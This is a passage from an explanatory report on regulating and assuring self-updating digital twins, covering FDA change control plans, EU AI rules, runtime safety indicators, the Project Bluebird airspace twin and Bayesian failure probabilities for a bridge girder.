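Finally, the plan needs a way to return to the previous version. Restoring the old parameters is easy, but by then the twin will have used the new ones to estimate the girder's condition. The operator therefore has to keep the raw readings and reprocess them with the old version. Otherwise the restored twin will start from an estimate that the faulty update produced.

### The medical device model

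The approach comes from medical regulation. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced the predetermined change control plan in a discussion paper on AI devices that change over time. Congress has since written such plans into law for every type of medical device. The FDA finalized its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

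The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains the three parts of a plan. The description of modifications lists each planned change and says whether people or software will make it and whether it will apply to every device or only locally. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage the data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

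One of the FDA's examples is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during an examination. The manufacturer's plan allows updates that make detection faster, as long as accuracy on both diseased and healthy tissue stays above a set level. Retraining makes processing 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, so the manufacturer can release the update and only has to document it. To use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA, because the plan did not include that change.

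The guidance also covers devices that learn continuously. The FDA suggests setting clear boundaries on how far automatic updates can go, and it encourages manufacturers to discuss them with the agency before applying. But the FDA had little experience to draw on when it finalised the guidance. In November 2024, an FDA official said that the agency had authorised change control plans but no adaptive AI devices, Healthcare Dive reported. Medical practice is therefore good evidence that an authority can approve future changes in advance, but much weaker evidence that this works when a system updates itself. The girder twin also has the history of only one girder to test against, whereas a manufacturer can test a retrained imaging model on scans from many patients.

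### European rules for systems that continue to learn

The EU's AI Act contains a similar provision. A high-risk AI system must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and must be assessed again after a substantial modification. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

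Under Recital 128 of the EU AI Act, changes that a system learns in use don't require a new conformity assessment if the provider planned them and the original assessment covered them. Changes that do require a new assessment include a new operating system or software architecture. A twin that adjusts a wear rate within stated limits would probably qualify for the exception. A twin that adds a new damage zone to its own model probably would not, unless the provider had planned for it.

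The Act is less strict than the FDA about who approves the limits. Annex III lists uses that include safety components in road traffic and in water, gas and electricity supply. For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own systems, so no outside body has to agree to the range of permitted changes.

Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A twin can easily create such a feedback loop. Suppose the girder twin overestimates the damage and the owner bans heavy trains. The girder then deteriorates more slowly, and the twin may lower its estimated rate of loss. When heavy trains return, its forecasts will be too optimistic. A plan could prevent this by making traffic load an input to the model, or by excluding readings taken during a ban.

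The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. It explains that technical standards and national arrangements for assessment were late. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU product laws in Annex I. The regulation also amended Article 43, but the Commission's online copy still shows the earlier wording.

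The same law narrows the definition of a safety component. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant solely to optimise performance or make a service more efficient fall outside the definition. A provider could therefore present a maintenance twin as a cost-saving tool, even though an error in its forecast could leave a cracked part in service.

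The Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It makes third-party assessment compulsory for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, as the European Parliament explains in its summary. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of this behaviour, so it is debatable whether the term covers a model frozen after training or a filter that re-estimates one parameter.

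The Machinery Regulation also relies on limits set in advance. The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and the regulation forbids changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A change can count as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer had not foreseen or planned it.

Before the Omnibus, the AI Act's high-risk rules were also due to apply directly to AI safety components in machines. Now the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists the provisions to carry over, which include the section with the rule on feedback loops but not Article 43. Unless the Commission adds an equivalent to Article 43, machine builders will have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's own wording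 about planned changes. For aviation, the Commission only has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes certain safety rules.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to the change for machinery because workers can be killed or seriously injured if the AI in it fails. EUROGIP is more cautious and expects the effect to depend on what the Commission writes.

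### A twin that tests its own updates

These laws leave developers to work out the tests. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, published in July 2026 by a team mostly at Northwestern University, demonstrates a full cycle of automatic detection, updating and testing. The twin in the study makes predictions with a neural network and updates by adjusting the network's parameters, so it is not Bayesian, but developers could use a similar cycle with a Bayesian model.

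The asset is a simulated 3D printer that melts stainless steel with a laser and builds a square outline, ten layers high, in about 6,000 time steps. The twin predicts the temperature and depth of the pool of molten metal 50 steps ahead, and a controller uses the predictions to set the laser power. From the fourth layer on, the controller must also keep the depth within limits, because a pool of the wrong depth can leave pores in the metal. It aims to meet each limit with 95% probability. Between steps 2,000 and 2,200, the team gradually replaced 7.3% of the steel with another grade, which made the pool hotter and deeper at the same laser power.

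To detect such a change, the software calculates how each new measurement would shift the parameters in the network's last layer if the network learned from it. While the model fits the process, these shifts vary around a known average. When the process changes, they tend in one direction. The alarm sounds when a running average of the shifts moves too far from the known average, with the threshold set for a nominal false alarm rate of one in 10,000. With the depth limits in force, it sounded about 300 steps after the steel began to change.

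The old model continues to control the laser while the software collects 300 steps of new data and trains a copy. The training leaves the network's 796,594 original parameters alone and fits a correction with 7,476 parameters, less than 1% as many. For each matrix of weights *W*, the correction is a single column of numbers *B* multiplied by a single row *A*:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A 100-by-100 matrix has 10,000 entries, but its correction has only 200 adjustable numbers, so the update is less likely to fit the noise in a short run of data.

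Both models then make predictions for another 50 samples not used in training, and the software compares their errors. To judge whether the improvement could be due to chance, it resamples the differences 10,000 times, in short blocks because errors at neighbouring steps are related. The new model replaces the old one only if its average error is lower at the 5% significance level. Otherwise training continues with more data, and after three failures in a row the system can stop and call for a person.

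The team compared this procedure with no updating and with a version that updated at every step without a test:

| Method | Steps with the pool too deep | Average deviation from target temperature (separate run without depth limits) |
|---|---|---|
| No updating | 46% | 56.5 K |
| Update at every step, no test | 18% | 43.3 K |
| Update after an alarm and a test | 15.5% | 34.7 K |

The percentages cover the 4,200 steps in which the depth limits applied. Tested updates reduced violations by two-thirds compared with no updating, but the 15.5% violation rate was still about three times the 5% that the controller was designed to allow. According to the paper, none of the methods fully restored the intended rate.

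Some of the excess probably comes from delay. After the alarm, the software takes at least 400 steps to collect data and test the new model, so the outdated model controls the laser for about 700 steps after the steel begins to change. That is longer than it takes to print a layer. In 30 runs of a simpler simulated system with abrupt changes, two of the methods that updated at every step generally had fewer violations over the whole run than the methods that waited. The paper attributes this partly to the same delay.

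A safety assessor could accept several parts of this procedure. Training a copy prevents an unfinished update from affecting the laser, and testing on fresh data guards against overfitting. Because the original network stays intact, engineers can identify each version by its correction and remove it if necessary. Stopping the machine is also a reasonable last resort for a printer, even though it spoils a part, but not for an aircraft in flight.

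But the test that decides whether an update goes live would not be enough, because it only compares the new model with the old one. If the old model's depth predictions are off by 40% on average and the new model's by 30%, the new model passes, even though both may be unfit to control a laser. An assessor would also want a fixed standard, such as a maximum error, or evidence that the twin's 90% prediction range contains about 90% of the measurements. The paper considers a requirement of this second type but warns that it could need far more data, or be impossible to meet in some conditions.

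The test also measures average error, which can fall even while the rare large errors that breach the depth limit get worse. It may cover few conditions, because one side of the square takes about 150 steps to print, so all the test data can come from between two corners. The molten metal behaves very differently at corners and at the start of a layer. Repeated attempts weaken the test further, because a new model that is no better than the old one has about a 5% chance of passing a single test but about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests.

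Once a new model takes over, the software needs another 700 steps to reset its alarm. The twin therefore has no working drift detector just when a bad update would start to do harm. The procedure also has no automatic return to the previous model. Developers could close these gaps without changing the basic cycle, but most remedies would require more data or more delay.

### Small steps and combined changes

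A plan that limits the size of each update can still allow a large total change. Suppose the girder twin may lower its rate of loss by up to 10% a month. After a year of maximum reductions, the rate would fall from 1 point a month to 0.28. For a girder with the same damage as before, the forecast time to the 30% repair threshold would rise from 16 months to 57.

The remedy is to measure each change from the version the authority approved, as well as from the latest one. The FDA recommends that impact assessments for medical devices compare every modified version with the unmodified device. With a floor of 0.8 points on the girder's rate of loss, the forecast could not exceed about 20 months, however many updates took place.

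However, assets change as they age, and a twin that reaches its cumulative limit has to stop adapting, perhaps when the asset is deteriorating fastest. Reaching the limit should therefore lead to an inspection and a new approval. Under the plan, the authority still has to reassess the twin, but less often.

Limits on individual parameters can also fail because the twin's behaviour depends on how the parameters combine. The previous section required the girder twin's estimate to reflect at least 75% of a sudden jump in damage within five readings. Suppose the plan lets the assumed monthly variation in damage fall from 1 point to 0.85 and the assumed sensor noise rise from 3 to 3.5. Each change makes the twin give new readings less weight. With either one alone, the estimate reflects 76% of the jump and the twin passes, but with both it reflects only 70% and the twin fails.

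In a neural network, the link between parameters and behaviour is much harder to work out. The small size of the correction in the printing study does not limit how far it can move the predictions.

A plan should therefore also limit the twin's outputs, as the FDA's imaging example does with accuracy. After every update, the software would repeat the five-reading test with the girder twin's actual combination of parameters. Because the twin has so few parameters, engineers could also check the whole permitted range beforehand, and perhaps prove that every combination in it is safe.

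Output limits can catch implausible results, but they miss errors that fall within the permitted range. The 16-month forecast for the corroding girder, for example, could fall within that range even though the true figure was 10 months. Only independent evidence, such as a load test, could show that the forecast was wrong.

### Limiting the consequences of a bad update

Some bad updates will pass any practical test, so developers can also limit the harm those updates do. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system while a simpler, separately assured controller stands by. A monitor checks whether the system is still in a region from which the simple controller can keep it safe. If the complex controller is about to take the system out of that region, the simple one takes over.

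ASTM F3269, an industry standard, applies the same idea to aircraft. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft more generally. The developer surrounds a function that is too complex for ordinary assurance with a monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function. The safety argument depends mainly on these simpler parts.

Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) gives the Boeing 777 as an industrial example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller is simpler and uses control laws based on the older 747's. Under normal control, the aircraft should stay within the range where the secondary controller can keep it stable. Neither controller learns in flight, but in principle the normal controller could change without weakening the safety argument, as long as the monitor and the secondary controller stayed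 the same.

For the unmanned aircraft with the damaged wing, a monitor could compare the raw strain readings with a fixed limit and allow only gentle turns once the readings exceeded it. The monitor must not rely on the twin's damage estimate, because if the twin estimates a 20% loss of stiffness when the real loss is 60%, a monitor using that estimate will not react. Even gentle turns are safe only up to a certain level of damage. Engineers would have to establish that level, and the aircraft would have to land before reaching it.

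Monitors work best when danger shows up in a measurement early enough for the fallback to help. The printer is well suited to a monitor because the study assumes that sensors can measure the depth of the molten pool. A monitor could have reduced the laser power during the 700 steps before the first update, when the twin underestimated the depth.

No monitor can check today whether a part will last another 16 months. For a maintenance twin, the natural fallback is a fixed inspection date that the twin may bring forward but not postpone. This protects against an overoptimistic update, but it gives up the savings from skipping unnecessary inspections.

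## The case for assurance that continues during operation

A fixed inspection date limits the harm a bad forecast can do, but it does not alert anyone that the forecast is wrong. Approval in advance has a similar weakness, because it depends on assumptions that may later stop holding. Supporters of continuous assurance want to keep using the assurance case after deployment, with its claims continually tested against measurements from operation and its evidence renewed by software where possible. If the evidence for a claim fails, the claim becomes an open question until someone resolves it.

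Assurance during operation is fairly new for digital twins. In *Digital Twins for Safety-Critical Systems*, King and Nicholson (2021) looked for existing ways to assure a twin of a safety-critical system. They found no substantive solutions and drew up a set of principles for use in any sector.

### Claims, indicators and responses

The basic mechanism comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars. The standard requires developers to attach safety performance indicators to claims in the assurance case. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, and a breach counts as evidence that the claim is false. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that this keeps a product safe only if engineers define enough indicators, collect and analyse the breaches in time,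 and respond adequately.

One assumption in the girder twin is that the sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. Engineers cannot observe those errors directly, but they can compare each reading with the twin's prediction. If the model is right, the differences have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and only about one reading in 20 should miss the prediction by more than 7 points. The indicator could be the number of such misses in the last twelve monthly readings, with three or more counting as a breach. When the model is right, chance alone produces a breach about 2% of the time. If the standard deviation of the sensor's errors doubles to 6 points, the probability of a breach rises to about 70%.

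A breach would mark the claim, and the claims that depend on it, as doubtful. It would not prove that the sensor had aged, since other errors in the twin also widen the gaps. It would also start a response that engineers had already planned. The bridge owner might stop heavy trains at once and test the sensor within a week. Engineers would then replace the sensor, or correct the noise figure and repeat every test that used it. Ratiu and colleagues list responses that range from widening safety margins to grounding a whole fleet, and that include changing the indicators themselves.

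UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which count accidents and other past failures, from leading indicators, which should give a warning before failures happen. It does not accept lagging indicators alone. It also requires developers to record which product version produced each piece of indicator data. This is harder for a twin that revises its parameters every month, because each version produces very little data.

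Some researchers give each claim a running score instead of treating it as either sound or doubtful. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, build on the "dynamic safety cases" that Denney, Pai and Habli proposed in 2015. They divide opinion about a claim into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. With *r* observations in favour and *s* against, these are:

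$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Their example is a neural network that detects traffic cones for a car approaching roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty below 0.001. They then added some uncertainty by hand, because the test data might not represent real roads. In simulated driving, a monitor takes ten camera frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the network misses at least half of the nearby cones.

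An ordinary Bayesian update would add the new counts to the old ones, so after a long good record the estimated success rate would hardly change. If all ten frames were violations, it would fall only from 95.6% to 95.2%. Herd and Heinemann therefore add the counts and then move some belief directly into disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations. In their simulations, confidence dropped as soon as violations appeared and recovered slowly.

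Making the score react faster in this way means it is no longer an ordinary probability. An operator can use it to decide when to act, but should not read a belief of 0.8 as an 80% chance that the claim is true.

### The twin of UK en route airspace

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air traffic control company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has published a detailed assurance case for its digital twin, which is designed for training and testing AI air traffic control agents. The twin represents the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages, from 19,500 to 66,000 feet, which controllers divide into 32 basic sectors. The project has records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including flight plans, controllers' instructions and radar positions about every six seconds.

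The twin can replay recorded traffic exactly as it flew. It can also simulate the aircraft in chosen sectors as they respond to an agent's instructions, while traffic elsewhere follows the recording. For this it needs a model of how aircraft fly. The industry's standard model, the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), works from the balance of energy. Leaving out a correction for air temperature, the rate of climb is:

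$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{(F - D)\,V}{m\,g}\,f(M)$$

Here *F* is thrust, *D* drag, *V* airspeed, *m* the aircraft's mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The factor *f*, which depends on the Mach number *M*, is the share of the energy that goes into changing height rather than speed. In a descent, drag exceeds thrust and the rate is negative.

A single predicted path can't represent the range of paths an aircraft might take, because controllers do not usually know its mass or exactly how the pilot will fly. If drag exceeds thrust by 30 kilonewtons at a steady 200 metres per second, a 65-tonne aircraft descends at about 1,850 feet a minute and a 55-tonne aircraft at about 2,190. After five minutes their heights differ by about 1,700 feet, which is more than the typical minimum vertical separation of 1,000 feet.

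The Bluebird team therefore lets drag, thrust and airspeed vary from flight to flight. For a descent, the drag at height *h* is:

$$D(h) = \mu(h) + \sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i(h)$$

The curve *μ* is the average for that type of aircraft. Each curve *φ* is a typical way flights differ from the average, and its weight *α* sets how much a particular flight differs in that way. For each simulated aircraft, the model draws weights from a distribution fitted to past flights, and BADA's equation turns the result into a path. With all the weights at zero, the model gives a single best prediction.

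In the published version, the team fits these distributions to recorded flights beforehand. The twin is therefore a good example of how to organise evidence about a probabilistic model, but not yet of how to assure one that revises its own parameters.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assurance case. The top-level claim is that the twin "has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses", which are training and testing AI agents. Accuracy is how closely the twin matches recorded data. Fidelity is how realistic it is, including whether it lacks any relevant component or breaks a physical law.

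Four arguments support the claim, arranged in the order that data moves through the twin. For the first three, the team compares the data pipeline with the real world, the virtual airspace with the data from the pipeline, and the predicted trajectories with replayed flights. The fourth covers whether the AI agents exchange information with the twin correctly, and whether assessors can measure the agents' performance and follow their plans. This order helps the team locate errors. If a simulated aircraft descends too early, for instance, the team can use a replay to check whether the trajectory model was wrong or the data pipeline had mislabelled the controller's instruction.

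Keane and colleagues work out one branch in detail, for descending Boeing 737-800s. The 737-800 is the most common aircraft type in the airspace, and descent is the hardest phase of flight to model. The claim is that simulated descents vary as real ones do. They test this by measuring the distance between the simulated and real distributions of airspeed, rate of descent and time to the bottom of the descent.

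It uses two measures. For the time to the bottom, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.158, so the share of simulated aircraft that have finished descending differs from the real share by up to about 16 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance is 31.8 seconds, which is the average amount the simulated times would have to shift to match the real distribution.

This claim has no fixed threshold for failure. Keane and colleagues explain that BADA offers no benchmark for spread because it gives only one path, and that a sensible limit would depend on the aircraft type and the amount of data. For now they consider whether the distributions look similar and whether new versions of the model improve on old ones. That is reasonable for research, but software cannot reopen a claim automatically without a threshold.

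Other claims do have thresholds. The table adds results from *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, the team's main description of the twin.

| Claim | Measure | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated 737-800 descents vary as real ones do | Distance between distributions of time to bottom of descent | None fixed | 0.158 and 31.8 seconds |
| The single best prediction of a 737-800 descent is accurate | Average error in airspeed and rate of descent | Smaller than BADA's | 16.8 knots against 23.0; 566 feet a minute against 1,009 |
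| The twin reproduces NATS's training exercises | Average position error in each exercise | 500 feet vertically, 2.5 nautical miles horizontally | Below both limits in all 31 exercises |
| GPT-5, a language model, generates traffic scenarios as requested | Benchmark tests passed | 100% | Met, with automatic feedback on errors |

The twin's errors for a descending 737-800 are 27% smaller than BADA's for airspeed and 44% smaller for rate of descent. However, the comparison uses one week of traffic from July 2019, and Keane and colleagues say the training data come from July to September 2019. The result shows that the model suits that summer's traffic better than a general-purpose model does. A live assurance case would also need to track how accuracy changes as airlines alter their fleets and procedures.

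The training exercises are a more practical test, because instructors at NATS's training college suggested the error thresholds. They judged that errors below these thresholds would have a negligible effect on which aircraft come into conflict. Trainees had run each exercise 32 times on the college's simulator, and the team repeated the trainees' instructions in the twin. But the results are averages over all aircraft, moments and runs. An average vertical error of 100 feet could mean that one aircraft in ten is 1,000 feet out and the rest have no error. Keane and colleagues also propose checking the largest error along each trajectory, which would reveal such an aircraft.

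They do not yet claim that the twin has been assured, even for training AI agents, and describe the case as a map of the evidence the team still has to produce. The case leaves out safety because the twin does not control real traffic. For operational use, they would expect stricter thresholds, a search for ways the twin could fail, and measures of extreme errors as well as averages. NATS has also adapted the twin to help recruit trainee controllers. The existing evidence may be useful there too, but someone has to check it against the new purpose.

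The next step is to run the twin on live traffic. For 2026 the project planned "shadow" trials, in which an AI agent would direct simulated copies of aircraft while human controllers directed the real ones. Karp and Iannotta, writing in *Aerospace America* before the equipment was complete, reported that data would flow only out of the operations room. This would prevent the agent's instructions from reaching a real aircraft.

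Keane and colleagues describe several checks for this stage. The twin would warn when its data were too old, and the team would compare the live stream with archived data for the same period. Software would also monitor whether the traffic stayed within the operating envelope and alert the agents when it did not, so that they would stop relying on the predictions. Wind needs a separate check because a live twin has to use forecasts, whereas a historical simulation can use later reconstructions of the weather.

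Most of these checks work immediately, but nobody can measure the error in a prediction until the aircraft has flown the route. Keane and colleagues therefore describe online validation as essentially a lagging indicator. In air traffic control the delay may be only a few minutes, but the girder twin's forecast of repair in 16 months could take more than a year to check. The team could estimate today's accuracy from recent results, but would then have to assure the estimation method too.

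Project DARTER is meant to develop this kind of assurance further. According to Digital Catapult's *UK Digital Twin Centre convenes leading universities to accelerate digital twin innovation* (2026), the Alan Turing Institute leads the 11-month project, which was announced on 15 May 2026 and covers twins in safety-critical settings, including air traffic control. The plans include automated data checks, model evaluation, drift detection and machine-readable evidence. Christopher Burr, who also worked on the airspace assurance case, said operators and regulators would be able to see a twin's trustworthiness in real time. No results had appeared by early December 2026. If work began with the announcement, the project should end around April 2027.

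### Renewing the evidence after a change

Industrial guidance already covers assurance throughout a twin's life. The October 2023 edition of DNV's recommended practice DNV-RP-A204, *Assurance of digital twins*, contains requirements and recommendations for every phase from concept to operation (DNV, 2023). For the design and introduction of a twin, it covers the maturity of the organisations involved, the quality of the twin and its integration with other systems. It also covers operation and maintenance once the twin is in service.

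DNV also considers the risk of relying on the twin's information, and aims to reduce safety and financial risks. An operator who assesses the risk of relying on a twin has reason to ask for stronger evidence about one that determines when a pressure vessel is inspected than about one that compiles energy reports.

Renewing all the evidence by hand after every update would be slow. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes automating part of this work. Before deployment, engineers use formal verification to prove mathematically that a model of the system has certain properties, and they mark the claims that depend on assumptions that can only be tested in operation. In service, some monitors check those assumptions and others track a confidence score for each claim. If the score falls below a set level,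 such as 0.95, the claim reopens.

After a change, engineers collect the monitor logs and reopened claims, then sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Each claim already has an estimate of the effort needed to produce new evidence. Software can repeat the proofs that take little effort, while people handle the claims that are critical or need more work. Once the new evidence is ready, the claim is closed again under a new version number.

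Suppose engineers correct the girder twin's noise figure from 3 to 6. The claim that the code applies Bayes' rule correctly remains valid. Software can immediately recalculate how the twin responds to a sudden jump in damage. The estimate now covers only 56% of the jump after five readings, so the claim that it meets the 75% requirement is invalid. The claim that the twin represents the real girder well enough is uncertain, and resolving it may take a new load test, which the framework can flag as necessary but can't carry out.

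So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works before deployment. Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store, slows down when radiation rises and stops if the radiation becomes critical. When an engineer saves a change to the list of properties, a plugin reruns PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in a model, and rewrites the matching part of the assurance case. Engineers still have to add the links to operational monitors by hand, and the monitors are future work. The demonstration therefore shows that software can keep an assurance case consistent with its proofs, which is easier than keeping it consistent with an ageing asset.

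### When the indicators miss the hazard

A hazard that no indicator measures well may grow while every indicator looks healthy. In the earlier example of the corroding girder, the twin forecast repair in 16 months when the true figure was 10. Yet the gaps between readings and predictions would shift by less than 2 points on average, which is hard to detect in noise of 3 points. The indicator that counts gaps of more than 7 points would breach its threshold in only about 6% of years.

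Ratiu and colleagues accept that an indicator covers only some of the ways in which its claim can fail, and that a large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator. They propose "meta-indicators" to monitor the indicators. One gives an alert when a loss occurs without warning from any lower-level indicator, and another when an indicator for a high-level claim fails but those below it do not.

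For the girder, an annual load test could serve this purpose. If it showed much more damage than the twin estimated, and no indicator had given a warning, the engineers would know that the indicators were inadequate. This reply is useful for hazards that produce near misses or that an independent test can reveal, but it is weak for rare, sudden failures, because the first event to show that the indicators are inadequate may be an accident.

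Automated evidence also depends on its thresholds. If the girder indicator's threshold were two large misses a year instead of three, it would detect the doubled sensor noise about 90% of the time instead of 70%, but false alarms would rise from about 2% of healthy years to 11%. The owner of a single bridge could tolerate that rate, but an owner of 200 would face about 22 false alarms a year, and staff might start to dismiss them.

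Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that setting thresholds may take extensive tuning in real applications. They suggest acting on a fall in confidence only after it has lasted for a set period, which prevents repeated switching but delays the response to a real fault. In their example, the simulator knew where every cone was. A monitor in a real car would need another source of information to discover which cones the network had missed.

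Long periods of good results can also mislead. Herd and Heinemann assume that successive windows of data are independent, and leave correlations between them to future work. If a car spends an hour on one clear stretch of road, each good window reduces the uncertainty as if it came from new conditions. For the girder, a dry summer could raise confidence without any evidence about how the damage grows in winter.

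Formal proofs avoid sampling error, but engineers can still prove the wrong thing. In the nuclear robot study, one property is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter its slower mode. As written, the formula requires only that the warning and the slower mode occur together at some point in the mission. A robot that slowed at the first warning and ignored the second could satisfy it. Rerunning the proof after every change would not expose this mistake, so a person has to review what each automatic check establishes.

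### Responsibility for a live assurance case

When an authority approves a fixed version, the roles are fairly clear. The developer supplies the evidence, the authority accepts it, and the operator uses the twin within the stated limits. A live case can make these roles less clear. Suppose the girder indicator breaches its threshold on a Friday night. The bridge owner sees the alert, the developer thinks the sensor has a temporary fault, and the regulator, which accepted the thresholds, gets quarterly summaries. If heavy trains keep running over the weekend, each party can argue that another should have stopped them.

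The University of Bath's *New Institute for Policy Research policy brief calls for stronger safeguards* (2026) summarises *Who is accountable when a digital twin gets it wrong?*, a November 2026 brief on digital twins of buildings, infrastructure and heritage sites. The brief draws on an event for experts from universities, industry and government. The participants identified poor data, models that nobody checks against the real asset, and too much reliance on automated outputs. They considered these systemic failures rather than isolated technical faults, and thought they needed coordinated action.

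The brief recommends that government and standards bodies clarify legal and operational accountability and set minimum requirements for data. The strictest rules would apply where a wrong output could kill people, cut essential services or destroy irreplaceable heritage. Asset owners would keep clear responsibility for safety-critical decisions and regularly check their models against the real assets. These recommendations come from expert discussion, not a study of accidents, but they show that people who work with twins regard accountability as unsettled.

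Supporters of live assurance reply that better records can make responsibility clearer. Herd and Heinemann expect operators to follow the indicators during use, while regulators may prefer periodic summaries and an audit trail showing how each violation affected a claim and what the operator did about it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one tool for developers to build and update the case, and another for government bodies or accredited third parties to check it. A registry would keep the verified versions for oversight organisations.

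Separate tools help investigators establish who knew what, but they don't settle who had to act. Some changes may also come from outside all three organisations. Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers can update the language models inside an AI system, and that the system's owner doesn't control these updates. The airspace twin's scenario generator uses a language model, and Keane and colleagues would require a separate claim for each model, such as GPT-5.

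Burr hopes DARTER will give regulators a live view, but if a regulator can see a breach as it happens and does nothing, the operator may treat the silence as consent. The parties could avoid this by agreeing beforehand who must respond to each breach, how quickly, and what happens if nobody does. For the girder, the default could be to ban heavy trains until a named engineer working for the bridge owner has closed the claim.

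## The case for using the twin's own probabilities as safety evidence

Some engineers would use the twin's output as evidence that the asset is safe, whereas a live assurance case treats that output as something to check against other measurements. A Bayesian twin holds a probability distribution over the asset's condition, so it can calculate the chance of failure today. Supporters think this figure describes the asset better than a design calculation made for a whole fleet, and that operators who act on it will run their assets more safely.

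DNV makes this case in a position paper on "probabilistic digital twins". Design-stage risk models have to cover everything that could happen in a system's lifetime, and they often give risk as an average over time. Once the asset is in service, the operator knows much of what the designers had to guess, and conditions vary less over the next week than over 25 years. Most twins make poor use of this knowledge because they simulate how the asset works but not how it can fail, and they leave out uncertainty. DNV proposes adding a layer of failure and degradation models, with fast approximations of the slower simulations, so that operators can see the current risk and compare plans.

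### The probability of failure after a reading

Structural reliability engineers say that a structure fails when demand exceeds capacity. In a steel beam, demand might be the stress under load, and capacity the stress at which the steel yields. If *x* is the unknown condition of the asset and $y_{1:t}$ all the data so far, the posterior probability of failure is:

$$P_f = P(\text{demand} > \text{capacity} \mid y_{1:t}) = \int_{\text{demand}(x) > \text{capacity}(x)} p(x \mid y_{1:t})\,dx$$

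The integral adds up the posterior probability of every condition in which the asset would fail.

For the girder, suppose the owner wants to know the chance that the stiffness loss already exceeds 20%, a stricter limit than the 30% repair threshold used so far. The loss is then the demand and 20% the capacity. Before the reading, the estimate was 10% with a standard deviation of 4 points. The reading of 16% changed these figures to 13.84% and 2.4 points:

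$$\text{before:}\quad \frac{20 - 10}{4} = 2.5 \text{ standard deviations, so } P_f \approx 0.62\%$$

$$\text{after:}\quad \frac{20 - 13.84}{2.4} \approx 2.57 \text{ standard deviations, so } P_f \approx 0.51\%$$

The estimated damage rose by nearly four points, yet the probability of exceeding the limit fell. The reading moved the mean towards the limit, but it also narrowed the uncertainty, which made very high losses less plausible, and this second effect was slightly larger. Any reading above 16.25% would have raised the probability. A reading of 20%, for example, would have raised it to 6.7%.

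An operator may find it hard to accept that the twin gives a slightly lower probability of the girder being over the limit after the sensor has shown more damage than anyone expected. A regulator would also want to know why bad news should ever count in favour of continued operation. The calculation is correct, but the result depends heavily on the noise figure. If the standard deviation of the sensor's errors is really 6 points instead of 3, the same reading raises the probability to 0.71%. A fall from 0.62% to 0.51% is not a good reason to change how a bridge is run.

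Measuring girders helps an owner decide which ones to inspect, but it doesn't make them safer. Averaged over all the readings the sensor might give, the posterior probability that a girder has lost more than 20% of its stiffness is still 0.62%, the same as the prior. Suppose an owner has 1,000 girders, all with this prior, and that the prior and the noise figure are right. About six girders have lost more than 20% of their stiffness. After one reading from each girder, about 106 have a measured loss above 16.25%, and on average those 106 include 94% of the dangerous ones. The owner can therefore find nearly all the dangerous girders with about a tenth of the inspections needed to check every girder.

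### Aircraft that share a safety factor

The twin's probabilities would replace methods like those the US Air Force uses to keep aircraft structures safe. *Digital Engineering for Improved Aircraft Structural Integrity Program Execution* (Babish, 2023) traces those methods to 1958, when five B-47 bombers broke up within a month, four of them from fatigue. Engineers began to test a full-scale airframe in the laboratory and divide the hours it survived by a "scatter factor" to allow for differences between aircraft. Later, an F-111 and an F-5 failed far short of the lives calculated this way. Since the 1970s, engineers have instead assumed that every critical location contains a flaw. They calculate how many flight hours the flaw would take to grow to a dangerous size, and inspect at half that time.

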